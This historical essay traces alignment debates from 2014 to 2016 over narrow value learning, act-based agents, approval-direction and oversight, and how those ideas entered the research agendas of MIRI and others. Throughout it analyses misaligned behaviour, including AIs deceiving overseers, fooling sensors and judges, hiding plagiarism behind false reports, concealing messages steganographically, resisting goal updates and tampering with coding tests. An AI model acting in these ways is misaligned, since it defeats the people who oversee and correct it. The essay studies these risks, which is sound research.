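| Keeps getting feedback | An adviser that revises its picture of someone's life goals as they age | The assistant booking Tuesday's appointment |
| Gets no more feedback | An AI that carries on after the person has died | A spam filter that nobody ever retrains |

The grid is clearer than either pair of definitions. It separates the danger of a wrong goal from the danger that nobody can correct it, and much of Christiano's case for narrow learning depends on feedback that can correct the goal. Shah replied that his point had always been about feedback, because people's instrumental goals would change over such a long time.

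Neither term's meaning became standard. *Positive Alignment* (2026) uses "ambitious value learning" as a heading for the history of the field, with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) as the example. The paper proposes supporting human flourishing now, among many people with different aims, without assuming that their wishes would ever converge. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses only "value learning". One of its test cases, which Christiano would have called narrow, is learning how drivers choose routes on a road network modelled on Shanghai's. Even there, the drivers' values are hard to separate because they are correlated. If the quick routes were usually cheap too, a driver's choices would not reveal whether speed or price mattered.

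Among people who worry about very powerful AI, a different contrast has largely replaced the one between narrow and ambitious value learning. *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025) compares AI that does what its users tell it with AI that acts on human values, and expects developers to try the obedient kind first. Its author hopes that people could then use obedient AI to work out how to build AI that acts on human values, which is similar to Christiano's hope for narrow learning.

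An AI that cares only about its latest instruction has a reason to stop anyone from changing it, just as a narrow learner may best achieve its current goals by switching off whatever updates them. One commenter on the 2025 essay argued that obedience does not settle conflicts between users, so an AI will need to weigh harm to other people sooner than the essay suggests. The architect's assistant has the same limitation, because it considers her colleagues only as far as she does.

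Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, would give large general-purpose models the single overriding objective of empowering particular people to guide, correct and control them. Christiano had listed staying in control of one's AI among the goals a narrow learner could pick up from its user, whereas Potham and Harms would build that goal in from the start.

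## The debate over agents without long-term goals, 2015–2016

Around the end of 2015, Christiano pointed out that the three kinds of AI he had been writing about all lacked goals for the distant future. He started calling them "act-based agents", a name he credited to Yudkowsky. MIRI mostly studied agents with long-term goals, and over the following months its researchers argued with Christiano, and with each other, about whether act-based agents were safer.

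### Three designs under one name

An act-based agent is guided by its user's short-term preferences about what to do now. Suppose a baker's software has to decide how much flour to order:

- An approval-directed agent orders the amount the baker would rate most highly.
- An imitation learner orders the amount the baker would tell it to order.
- A narrow value learner orders the amount that best serves the baker's current aims, such as filling next week's orders without waste.

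In "Act based agents", Christiano argued that such agents can tolerate large errors. Even an AI with a very vague understanding of people could guess that its user would not approve of being killed. He pictured the right interpretation of a person's preferences at the centre of a huge crater of good-enough ones. An AI that landed anywhere in the crater would ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would eventually lead it to the right behaviour.

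The drawback is that the agent has only as much foresight as its user, so the user has to keep up with it. Christiano thought users might realistically manage this, since they could have the extra time and AI help he had proposed in 2014, or leave decisions to people they trust, such as the company's engineers. He also thought the arrangement had to last only until society was perhaps ten or a hundred times more capable, when all existing thinking about AI would be obsolete.

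Christiano admitted that he couldn't say exactly what makes a preference "narrow". Someone choosing a chess move may want to castle, to keep a bishop, to win the game, to earn respect for their research team, or to live a fulfilling life. Each goal is broader than the one before, and he did not know at what point in this sequence mistakes become dangerous.

### Taylor's conversation with Soares

Jessica Taylor of MIRI discussed these agents with Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director since 2015, and summarized the discussion in "Notes from a conversation on act-based and goal-directed systems". MIRI listed the summary among the forum's new posts on 5 March 2016.

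Taylor doubted that anyone could give an AI a goal by finding a concept such as "paperclip" in its model of the world and telling the AI to pursue it. Soares replied that people learn concepts from a few examples, so an AI might too, if the concept is a natural one. He thought "corrigibility", an AI's willingness to accept correction, might be natural because a superintelligence would probably want its own helpers to have it.

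Soares agreed with Taylor that act-based designs have an important advantage, because their predictions can be checked against what happens. Suppose one program gives a 90 percent chance that a baker will approve of each order, and another gives 20 percent. If the baker approves of three orders in a row, the first program has assigned this result a probability of 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 and the second 0.2³ = 0.008, so the evidence favours the first by about 91 to 1. No similar test can show which of two internal concepts represents paperclips. Soares also agreed that predictions of people would probably be the best basis for the goals of the first powerful AIs, though he was less pessimistic than Taylor about the alternatives.

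He still wanted a theory of goal-directed agents. His target was a "logic optimizer", which receives a description of its environment as a computer program and makes that environment score as high as possible on a simple measure. Taylor objected that the things people care about are hard to express in terms of physics or logic, but could see a use for logic optimizers inside an AI, on tasks such as finding the x that makes f(x) largest. The AI needs only one good optimizer for such a task, because it can check the suggestions. If three optimizers suggest inputs that score 4, 9 and 2, it can use the second. The main danger is that all the best optimizers might have goals about the outside world.

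Past experience was only weak evidence about whether such theory would be useful. Shane Legg and Jürgen Schmidhuber had worked on idealized agents before contributing to deep learning. Taylor guessed that the theory had helped them, but recognized that able researchers might just be more drawn to it.

### Kosoy's case for a definition of value

In the comments, Kosoy defended the 2014 plan, which was to define what it means for an agent in the physical world to have values and then use a formal procedure to extract those values from humans. The dispute was not simply between outsiders and MIRI, since Kosoy was by then a paid MIRI associate, and the plan's critics were Taylor, who was on MIRI's staff, and Christiano, who wasn't.

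Kosoy thought it very dangerous for an AI to serve people's short-term preferences, and compared it to letting an ape use the control panel for nuclear missiles. It might be acceptable for a while, to block a worse AI, but probably not in the long run. An AI that seeks approval has less reason to take over the world, but it searches for whatever people will approve of most, which might be an extraordinarily persuasive idea that spreads like a virus.

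Christiano's side gave a reasonable answer to the ape comparison by saying that the user would have an AI's help in making decisions. The persuasion argument is harder to answer because it is about the AI's help itself. Christiano himself regarded overseeing an AI that knows more than its overseer as an essential unsolved step.

Taylor's main objection to Kosoy's plan was that nobody could tell if the procedure had extracted the wrong values. Its designers would have to get decision theory, the prior and most of cognitive science right on the first attempt. A method for using short-term predictions might have flaws too, but Taylor expected it to be much easier to design.

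Kosoy agreed that testing was very hard, but proposed having a powerful AI that only does mathematics check how the extracted utility function evaluates simple, precisely described situations. Passing these tests would not rule out a disastrous result in a complicated situation, but Kosoy argued that passing them is stronger evidence when there are already principled reasons to think the function is right.

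Kosoy also argued that the designers could leave the psychology to the AI if they could state what would make such research successful and put that into its goal. To show that the task was possible, Kosoy imagined thousands of brilliant people studying a cooperative alien species for many generations, and held that they would surely come to understand its values. If they did the same with a second species and a third, the work would begin to look like discovering laws of nature, which the universal prior was supposed to capture in mathematical form.

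This comparison does not address Taylor's objection. A wrong account of someone's values may predict their behaviour perfectly, as Mindermann and Armstrong proved two years later, whereas a wrong law of nature eventually makes a false prediction. Christiano's complaint was different: he already assumed that the AI would be extremely good at inference, and he wanted to know what question Kosoy would give it.

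They also disagreed about human preferences. Christiano did not think that a function assigning a value to each situation could describe even his own behaviour. In his view, people might consist of several processes with different goals. Their preferences might change over time or depend on the available options, and their wishes about their own preferences might develop differently depending on what they happened to think about first. Kosoy replied that if there is nothing people are imperfectly trying to achieve, it is hard to see how any choice could be a mistake, and that people who notice a bias in themselves usually think they did something stupid, not that they have no idea what they want.

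The two positions turned out to be closer than this suggests. Christiano agreed that people would be happy to see some utility functions maximized, and that observing people is the way to find one. He rejected only calculating one directly from their behavior. Kosoy held that a paperclip maximizer is bad because it kills everyone, no matter who approved the plan to build it. Christiano replied that people mostly approve of plans whose consequences they like.

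Christiano and Kosoy still disagreed on a factual question about computation, and neither proved their position. Christiano suspected that Kosoy's method relied so heavily on an AI transferring its skills to new cases that one might as well train it to pursue any goal someone can write in symbols. Kosoy thought this was fundamentally impossible, because even people can judge a mathematical statement only if it is the kind that tends to have a short proof or refutation. Christiano answered that people can still work towards something they cannot calculate. For example, someone who wants to carry out whatever a council will decide in a thousand years can't predict the decision, but can protect the council and save money for it.

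Kosoy conceded in a comment that Christiano's hypothetical deliberation might work, even without a theory of agents in the physical world. Kosoy later withdrew the second point, adding to the comment that a reply to Wei Dai contains a strong argument for keeping the theory.

### Does a predictor need a theory of planning?

Another of Soares's arguments could undermine the main attraction of act-based agents. People make plans, he argued, so a program that predicts people well must do some planning of its own. If its designers don't understand planning, they probably can't build it. And if the program simulates people in enough detail, the simulated people might try to escape.

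One commenter had heard this argument from Soares before and was not convinced. The commenter asked why planners should be different from programs that learn to predict the weather without their designers giving them special faculties for it. Taylor was not sure the argument worked but tried to state it as well as possible, and answered that the length of the task matters. A program might use quick pattern recognition to predict what someone will say after thinking for a minute. To predict what they will say after two weeks of original research, it has to work out which thoughts are worth having, and its designers may not understand how it does this.

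The example under discussion was a neural Turing machine, a neural network with a memory it can read and write. Taylor accepted that such a network could learn to plan without anyone understanding how, but questioned whether it would be safe. It might be very good at planning but mediocre at working out what people want. It could then make good predictions in training and later produce an expert plan for the wrong goal. At the extreme, it might have a goal of its own and predict correctly except when a false prediction served that goal. Taylor thought a perfectly accurate predictor would be safe, but one that was only fairly accurate might not be.

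Christiano thought Soares and Yudkowsky were mostly right about what powerful predictors would contain, but disagreed about what researchers should do. One reason was his earlier point that an AI that defers to people does not need the right decision theory or prior from the start. *Abstract approval-direction* attributes MIRI's approach to the view that, without a theory of rational action, researchers cannot say what they want a system to do, let alone prove that it will do it.

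The best reply to Christiano was that unsolved philosophical problems had already produced some nasty surprises, such as blackmail by distant superintelligences and Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises a reward so enormous that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying. An AI might meet the next such problem before anyone has thought of it. Christiano saw some merit in this, but expected people to handle such problems about as badly without act-based AI. He thought the problems were much less urgent than controlling AI, unless decisions about AI commit people for a very long time.

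Christiano also thought Yudkowsky had not seriously considered the case in which reinforcement learning teaches a neural network how to think. Yudkowsky often warned that safety methods for deep learning would not carry over to extremely powerful systems, but Christiano thought deep learning could plausibly be central to those systems.

Finally, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about what to work on first. Christiano wanted to start by solving the alignment problem for existing methods, partly because researchers can study those in detail and partly because the work matters most if powerful AI comes soon. As he understood it, Yudkowsky expected the biggest difficulties to come with new methods and thought aligning existing ones might be impossible anyway. This disagreement depends on a forecast of how AI will develop.

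### Christiano and Yudkowsky on Arbital

Yudkowsky was explaining alignment concepts on Arbital, which also hosted copies of Christiano's posts, so the two could answer each other there. Yudkowsky objected to the optimism about the crater. He argued that an AI that learns to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximizes expected utility, but get their values slightly wrong. It might then kill its user because doing so scores highest under those values.

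Christiano was "not impressed by this objection". He argued that any person would find the prediction comically bad, so the question was how hard it would be for an AI to notice that it was wrong, or at least doubtful. Ryan Carey, another commenter, thought the crater might exist for actions like those people normally take, but that an AI searching for the best possible action would move beyond those actions and could end up with something catastrophic that nobody foresaw.

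#### Replacing the person with a prediction

The longest exchange compared act-based agents with what Yudkowsky called genies, which carry out orders from people and check with them along the way. Christiano thought a genie would take up far too much human time. If every important decision requires advice from ten other genies, and each of those needs advice from ten more, four rounds lead to 10,000 requests for human attention.

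Christiano therefore proposed turning a genie into a "pseudo-genie". When the genie would have consulted a person, the pseudo-genie usually predicts the person's answer and acts on the prediction, and only occasionally asks. He claimed that a pseudo-genie causes a catastrophe only if it predicts an answer wrongly or the original genie would have caused a catastrophe. He added that if the person behaves sensibly, a wrong prediction could cause a catastrophe only if it were obviously and badly wrong.

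Yudkowsky mostly accepted the first claim, but he did not expect the genies people would want to build to predict their orders reliably at the most critical moments. He answered the second with an example of ten barrels whose contents only the person can see. The first nine hold red balls, and the person says "red" each time. The AI predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The person finds the mistake ridiculous, but the prediction was reasonable given what the AI had seen. The barrels stood for things like values and decision theory, where an AI that starts from a different answer than humans will not reach the human one, however intelligent it is.

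Small errors might also add up. Suppose a person has a 1 percent chance of giving a particular warning in each round of orders. Over 100 independent rounds, the chance that they give it at least once is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. A pseudo-genie that always assumes the most likely answer never predicts the warning, although each of its predictions is reasonable. Christiano thought an AI could learn to recognize instructions with even a 1 percent chance of provoking a vigorous objection. That would deal with this case, as long as nothing is searching for instructions that the AI wrongly classifies as harmless.

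Christiano mainly argued that such errors would not look malicious. An AI that slightly misunderstood what people want would do some things they regret, but as long as it understood that it should do what they want, it would have no alien goal to pursue intelligently. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought a pseudo-genie would predict that its user would give fatal orders. Yudkowsky said yes for early genies. For later ones, he thought Christiano had not yet specified a design in which everything that kills the user is a prediction error. He thought such a design would be a full solution in principle, and that Christiano was taking it for granted.

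Yudkowsky preferred to start with something more limited. He thought it might be much easier to get an AI to make a burrito without needless side effects than to get it to predict what people would think of AIs making burritos and the long-term effects on society. He compared the whole problem to building a space shuttle, which a single faulty seal can destroy. He thought Christiano did not share his sense that enough small-looking flaws add up to "automatic death". Christiano agreed that they differed about the odds of disaster, but thought most of their practical disagreements came from different approaches to research.

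#### Learning or solving by hand

One of those approaches was to turn as much of the problem as possible into machine learning. If someone orders an act-based agent to paint all the cars pink, it treats the order as evidence about which steps the person would approve of. Christiano wanted it to learn, in the same way, that people reject plans with big side effects. Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to learn this easily and wanted researchers to work it out themselves.

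Christiano pointed out that programmers had a poor record of writing rules by hand for things that machines could learn. He added that later researchers would have better learning methods, so people in 2016 should concentrate on whatever learning could not solve. He suggested that the two of them could at least agree that which parts would be hard to learn was an empirical question.

Yudkowsky answered that the test might come too late. If a simple system misbehaved, Christiano could say that a more powerful one would predict people better, and if it behaved well, Yudkowsky could say that the experiment had left out the dangerous part. Yudkowsky also cared more about understanding how a system works inside, but he did not object to pursuing both approaches at once.

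### What changed afterwards

After the conversation with Soares, Taylor planned to work in the near future on both act-based agents, roughly following Christiano's research agenda, and logic optimizers. MIRI's *May 2016 Newsletter* (2016) then announced a programme on advanced systems inspired by neural networks, with half of the research team working on ways to specify goals and guard against errors. According to an October 2016 comment under *MIRI Update and Fundraising Case*, this agenda assumes that there may not be much time and that AI may be hardly more principled than the deep learning of the day. MIRI was now preparing for the case Christiano considered most urgent, though it's hard to tell how much he influenced this.

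The broader disagreement continued into 2021, when Richard Ngo told Yudkowsky he found it plausible that people would build AIs that understand the world much better than humans do but are much less inclined to pursue large goals. In *Possibility of act-based agents*, Rice distinguishes two worries about such agents. The familiar one is that an act-based agent will deceive its overseer to win approval. The other is that the agent may find that the best way to predict its overseer is to create something goal-directed inside itself, which eventually takes control. Taylor had described much the same danger in 2016.

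*Context dependent consequentialism* is a later debate between Gillen and mattmacdermott about whether high capability alone leads to long-term goals. Gillen argues that a very capable AI will have the same goals in every context, because it would drop context-dependent goals after reflecting on them. Mattmacdermott finds some key parts of this argument shaky.

The AI systems of 2025 and 2026 settle part of the 2016 dispute. Developers have trained neural networks to predict what people write, including their plans and reasoning, without first working out a theory of planning. This counts against Soares's claim that building such a predictor would require that theory, but not against Taylor's worry about whether the predictor is safe. Developers also now use reinforcement learning to train leading models to think through hard problems, the case Christiano accused Yudkowsky of neglecting.

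Today's language models can also predict that people would object to fatal orders, which supports Christiano's view of how hard such predictions are. But the models that tampered with their coding tests show that accurate prediction is not enough if training rewards something else.

Those models are not a fair test of act-based agents, because their developers reward them for the results of long tasks. The MONA experiments were a fairer test, but they did not include an AI that understands the situation better than the people judging it, which is where Yudkowsky expected the trouble to start.

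## From blog posts to research agendas and papers, 2014–2016

While Christiano and Yudkowsky argued, other people were writing research agendas, which list the problems a field should work on next. Four documents from these years show which of the outsiders' ideas made it into such agendas. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out MIRI's agenda, most of it about logic and decision theory. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) is about how a machine could learn what people value. The other two are about machine learning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) was a second agenda for MIRI, and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) came from researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

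### Counting the references

The table counts each entry in a reference list once, no matter how often the text cites it. "Blog or forum" covers posts, comments and one entry for a whole blog. It excludes technical reports, open letters, talks and other web pages, such as a correction that Hibbard put on a university site. An entry counts as outside work if none of its authors had held a research post at MIRI, FHI or Hutter's group before the citing document came out. Some affiliations are debatable, so the totals for outside work could be off by two or three.

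| Document | All references | Outside work | Blog or forum | Blog or forum, outside work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares and Fallenstein, 2014 | 56 | 34 | 2 | 2 |
| Soares, 2015 | 20 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Taylor and colleagues, 2016 | 112 | 93 | 7 | 7 |
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | 170 | 153 | 4 | 4 |

Most of the outside work cited is ordinary academic research. Blog and forum entries make up 15 of the 358 references, or about 4 percent. Christiano wrote nine of the fifteen, counting one post twice because both early MIRI documents cite it. A comment by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, also appears twice. Olah wrote or co-wrote two of the others, Steinhardt wrote one, and the last is by Bensinger, who later handled MIRI's communications.

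The four entries in the last row are weak evidence that anyone was reading outsiders' blogs, because Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt were citing themselves. Amodei and colleagues give no venue for two other entries, Armstrong's "The mathematics of reduced impact: help needed" and Neil Lawrence's discussion of Bostrom's book. Both look like blog posts, and including them would raise the count from four to six.

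Only Bensinger's entry mentions LessWrong, and none mentions MIRI's research forum, although Taylor and LaVictoire wrote for the forum and co-wrote MIRI's 2016 agenda. MIRI did use blogs to publicize its own work. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced its report *The Value Learning Problem* on the institute's blog on 29 January and invited discussion. A LessWrong post with the same title as the report also announced it.

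The counts miss some influence. Soares and Fallenstein attribute updateless decision theory (UDT) to Wei Dai and credit the theory with pointing to tractable open problems, but they cite a MIRI report by Daniel Hintze for it. Both early MIRI documents omit Dewey's 2011 paper on value learners and refer readers to Bostrom's chapter on the subject instead.

MIRI also turned some informal work into reports. MIRI or its predecessor had published 14 of the agenda's 56 references, including one by Christiano on probability and logic and one by Demski and Will Sawin. Outsiders could therefore get their mathematics into the agenda through MIRI reports, but Christiano's ideas about an AI's goals were still on his blog.

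### Indirect normativity: mentioned, then altered

Soares and Fallenstein discussed indirect normativity in a few lines, asking how a system should handle moral questions that its operators can't answer. They thought most of the work was still philosophy, and wrote that Christiano "has sketched one possible method", citing an August 2014 blog post that returned to the subject of the 2012 essay. In his own report, Soares wrote that Christiano "informally proposes one mechanism", although the idea's main attraction was its formal definition. Neither document explains how the method works.

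Soares explained what could go wrong if an AI, instead of simulating years of reflection, searched for the moral arguments that would permanently change its operators' minds. A powerful search could turn up arguments that cause a breakdown or a religious conversion. The programmers would want to exclude invalid arguments, but an operator asked to check an invalid argument would call it valid if it were persuasive enough. Christiano's definition is less exposed to this problem because the person in it decides what to read and think about, though that person could still run such a search.

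In *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, an earlier version of the agenda, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) also considered using indirect normativity to avoid the theoretical work. Programmers could build a system that makes good enough decisions in a limited domain, then let it work out which decision theory people would have wanted it to use. Christiano had hoped for something similar. Soares and Fallenstein replied that "modern knowledge is not sufficient even for an indirect approach", because people would first need enough theory to be confident that the system would carry out the procedure correctly. The revised text drops this passage but still warns against delegating a task before anyone understands exactly what the task is.

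In 2016 Taylor and colleagues returned to the idea in a form that programmers could train an AI to follow. They suggested that an AI might safely aim to "do what a trusted human would have done" after some time to think. They cited Christiano's argument that, if the AI does this well, the outcome is no worse than if the trusted human had the AI's abilities.

This resembles the 2012 definition, but without the unlimited time and the imaginary computer. The system would learn from a large collection of questions and one person's answers to them. Taylor and colleagues discuss a method in which one program generates answers and a second tries to distinguish them from the person's. The first program is trained to produce answers that the second mistakes for the person's. If the second can assess grammar but not content, however, the first learns only to produce grammatical answers.

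### Approval: adopted as a problem, altered for experiments

Christiano posted "Approval-directed agents" in December 2014, too late for the first agenda. Taylor and colleagues used the name, cited two of his later posts on the subject and included informed oversight, one of his open questions, among their eight research topics. They also pointed to an academic forerunner, TAMER, a 2009 system that learned from a human trainer's short-term approval.

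Christiano had hoped that an overseer smarter than the agent could judge it reliably. By April 2016 he had found a flaw in this idea, which Taylor and colleagues illustrate with a program that writes novels. The program may be much less intelligent than its human judge, but it can copy and reword an old novel. The judge would spot the copying if shown both books, but doesn't know which book to look for.

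In their other example, one program hides an encrypted message in a picture of a cat, and a second program can't find the message without the key, no matter how intelligent the program is. This resembles the undetectable secret message in the debate over Kosoy's training scheme.

Christiano proposed that the system submit a report with each action. The novelist, for instance, would list the books it had drawn on. Training would have to reward an informative report even when it lowers the score for the novel. Suppose a copied novel scores 0.9 if the judge misses the copying and 0.1 otherwise, and a full report earns 1 more. The system would score 1.1 in total by disclosing the copying and 0.9 by hiding it. But a judge who can't detect plagiarism may not notice that a book is missing from the list either, in which case the system would score 1.9 with a false report. Taylor and colleagues thought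 it unclear what a good report should contain, since the system might do something wrong that nobody had thought to ask about.

Amodei and colleagues recast oversight as a problem of limited time for evaluation, which they called scalable oversight. Their example is a robot that cleans offices. Its designers might care how happy the user would be after "a few hours looking at the result in detail", but nobody has time to inspect every practice run this way. Under their main proposal, semi-supervised reinforcement learning, the robot receives its reward signal for only a few runs but is evaluated on all of them.

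As an invented example, suppose the robot practises 10,000 times and a thorough inspection takes three hours. Inspecting every run would take 30,000 hours, but inspecting one in a hundred would take only 300. The robot may learn from these inspections that the user's answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the verdict well, and later that checking for visible dirt works nearly as well and takes even less effort. It has no reason to sweep the dirt under a rug, because that would make the user's reaction a worse guide to the real reward.

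In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues acknowledge that this discussion "draws heavily on an informal essay" by one of them, and they link to Christiano's blog. The idea is also close to his 2014 bootstrapping procedure, in which Arthur usually acted without asking and Hugh rated only a sample of his actions. But Amodei and colleagues left out the part in which the agent helps its overseer become a better judge, and they said little about deception. Taylor and colleagues distinguished scalable oversight, where feedback takes a lot of effort to provide, from informed oversight, where it may take little effort but the system is complex and may be deceiving the overseer.

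The change made the idea much easier to test. Amodei and colleagues suggested starting with the simple task of balancing a pole on a cart, with the reward visible in a random 10 percent of attempts, and then moving on to Atari games.

### Methods that keep working: adopted

Taylor and colleagues opened their agenda by requiring that solutions to all eight topics keep working as systems become more intelligent. Citing Christiano's post "Scalable AI control", they wrote that if alignment methods "cannot scale with intelligence", a gap will open between what people can do safely and what they can do efficiently. They therefore ruled out any solution that works only because the system doesn't know some fact or hasn't thought of some strategy.

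They applied this to a machine whose job is to put a sandwich in a room. A camera, a scale and a person with a button check the result. The machine could show the camera a printed photograph, put a rock of the right weight on the scale and trick the person into pressing the button. Better sensors would stop a simple machine, but a more capable one might fool them all.

MIRI already knew that tests on weak systems can mislead, since Yudkowsky had made the point at the 2013 meeting. Christiano contributed the standard he had proposed for approval-directed agents, that safety should require little extra time or other resources. If the safe way to design a drug takes ten years and the unsafe way takes one, somebody will probably choose the unsafe way. Taylor and colleagues also accepted this standard, calling solutions unsatisfactory if they work in theory but require too many resources in practice.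 The standard counts against imitation, because a program that copies an engineer designing a jet engine may need a detailed model of the engineer's mind, and building that could be harder than training a program to design engines.

Amodei and colleagues use "scalable" mostly to mean making limited human attention go further. They wanted their work to stay relevant as systems became more autonomous, but did not require a method to work for a superintelligence.

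### Narrow value learning: missing

In January 2015, Soares distinguished a concrete goal, such as curing cancer and then waiting for instructions, from a goal like doing what the operator would want with more knowledge and time to think. This came close to the idea of narrow value learning, though none of the four documents uses that term. Christiano's essay on narrow and ambitious value learning appeared later that year, so Soares can't have taken the distinction from it. Soares thought that even the concrete goal required detailed knowledge of what people value, because a superintelligence might cure cancer by kidnapping test subjects.

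Soares and Fallenstein likewise anticipated part of Christiano's "easy goal inference problem" when they asked how to extract an operator's preferences from a model that may become arbitrarily accurate. Either ideas were moving from papers to blogs as well as from blogs to papers, or people who talked to each other were reaching the same ideas separately.

MIRI's authors could have cited Christiano's essays on either subject by 2016, but didn't. Taylor and colleagues warned that inverse reinforcement learning assumes people are pursuing a reward, when they are often "irrational, ill-informed, incompetent, and immoral". For work on this problem, they instead cited an academic paper by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, who had modeled people with false beliefs and inconsistent preferences.

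### Why Christiano's ideas travelled furthest

Several explanations are plausible. Christiano wrote a lot, knew people at MIRI, received a grant, co-wrote one of the four documents and turned to machine learning just as it was becoming the dominant approach in AI. Comparing him with the other five outsiders helps narrow these down.

| Writer | MIRI workshops by mid-2016 | Pay for alignment research | Main subject | Blog or forum entries | Other entries |
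|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Yes | Grant from the Future of Life Institute | Logic, then oversight of learning systems | 9 | 3 |
| Demski | Yes | MIRI, from 2015 | Probability and logic | 0 | 2 |
| Kosoy | Yes | MIRI, from 2015 | Formal theory of agents and values | 0 | 0 |
| Dai | Yes | – | Decision theory | 0 | 0 |
| Slepnev | Yes | – | Decision theory | 0 | 0 |
| Nesov | – | – | Decision theory | 0 | 0 |

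All six people posted their ideas online. Kosoy also attended workshops and was paid, but appears in none of the four reference lists, so even all three together can't have been enough to guarantee a citation. Six people are too few to isolate a single cause, especially since Christiano had every advantage at once.

#### The workshop of November 2012

Christiano's reputation at MIRI owed a lot to logic. At its first research workshop, the participants took up an old problem. A formal language that can express arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is false", which is true if it is false and false if it is true. They replaced truth with probability. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is less than ½":

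G ↔ P(G) < ½

This still leads to a contradiction if the system knows its own probabilities exactly. If P(G) is below ½, the system is certain that G is true, so P(G) should be 1. If P(G) is ½ or more, the system is certain that G is false, so P(G) should be 0. The participants' solution was to let the system know its probabilities to any precision short of exactness. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

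if a < P(φ) < b, then P(a < P(φ) < b) = 1

P(G) can now be exactly ½. The system assigns probability 1 to P(G) lying between 0.499 and 0.501, but only probability ½ to P(G) being below ½. Since G states that P(G) is below ½, G also has probability ½, and there is no contradiction. The participants proved that a consistent set of probabilities with this property exists for the whole language.

The result is about self-reference and does not directly address what goal to give an AI. It also left open MIRI's own problem of how an agent can trust a successor that reasons as it does. Soares and Fallenstein reported that many of the obstacles to such trust carry over to early probabilistic logics. But the result made Christiano a collaborator whose work MIRI valued, and the 2014 agenda reflects this. Two of his three entries there are mathematical, the report on probability and logic and a paper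 with MIRI staff about programs that cooperate by proving things about each other's code. The third is the blog post, which the agenda covers in one sentence.

#### Conversations and posts

The best evidence for personal contact is from 2016, when Taylor and colleagues wrote that conversations with Christiano had inspired some of their topics and thanked him for "seeding many of the initial ideas". They said he had strongly influenced two topics in particular, informed oversight and human imitation.

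Taylor and colleagues also cite six of the posts, each for a particular argument or proposal. The posts date from September 2015 to April 2016, so the blog had made the ideas citable within months. If the ideas had been shared only in conversation, MIRI's readers would have seen an acknowledgement but could not have looked up the details.

#### The grant and the joint paper

According to the acknowledgements in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (Amodei et al., 2016), a 2015 grant from the Future of Life Institute supported Christiano. He did a smaller part of the work as a contractor and at OpenAI. The grant helps explain how he could write so much, but MIRI's interest in him predated it, as he had been attending MIRI workshops since 2012.

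Christiano's place in *Concrete Problems* is largely explained by his co-authorship. Amodei and colleagues say that informal posts by two of them, Christiano and Steinhardt, "provided inspiration for parts of the present document". Amodei and Steinhardt had also attended the 2013 meeting with Yudkowsky, so they had been discussing the same problems for years. Co-authorship can't explain Christiano's place in the second MIRI agenda, which cites far more of his posts even though he didn't co-write it.

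#### The turn to machine learning

The difference between MIRI's two agendas is the strongest evidence that subject matter was important. In 2014 the institute knew Christiano well and cited one of his posts. Two years later it cited six and based two of its eight topics largely on his ideas. MIRI had personal contact with him both times, so contact alone can't explain the change.

Both Christiano and MIRI had moved toward machine learning in the meantime. MIRI's 2014 agenda cites no papers on neural networks, while its 2016 agenda cites dozens of machine-learning papers. Christiano's posts about training and overseeing machine-learning systems were now relevant, whereas Kosoy, Demski, Dai and Slepnev had mostly written about logic, decision theory and idealized agents.

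Most likely, people listened to Christiano because they were in contact with him, and found his later posts useful because of progress in machine learning. The grant gave him time to write those posts. They might have had much less effect if deep learning had stalled.

Researchers outside MIRI also came to treat the work that grew out of the posts as ordinary literature. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research plan for training agents on users' feedback, cites Soares, Amodei and colleagues, Taylor and colleagues, and Christiano among the sources of its problem definitions.

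In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind tested a practical form of oversight. They repeatedly asked people to choose between two short clips of an agent's behaviour and trained a model to predict their choices. Agents rewarded by this model learned Atari games and simulated movements such as a backflip, although people had judged less than 1 percent of the agents' behaviour.
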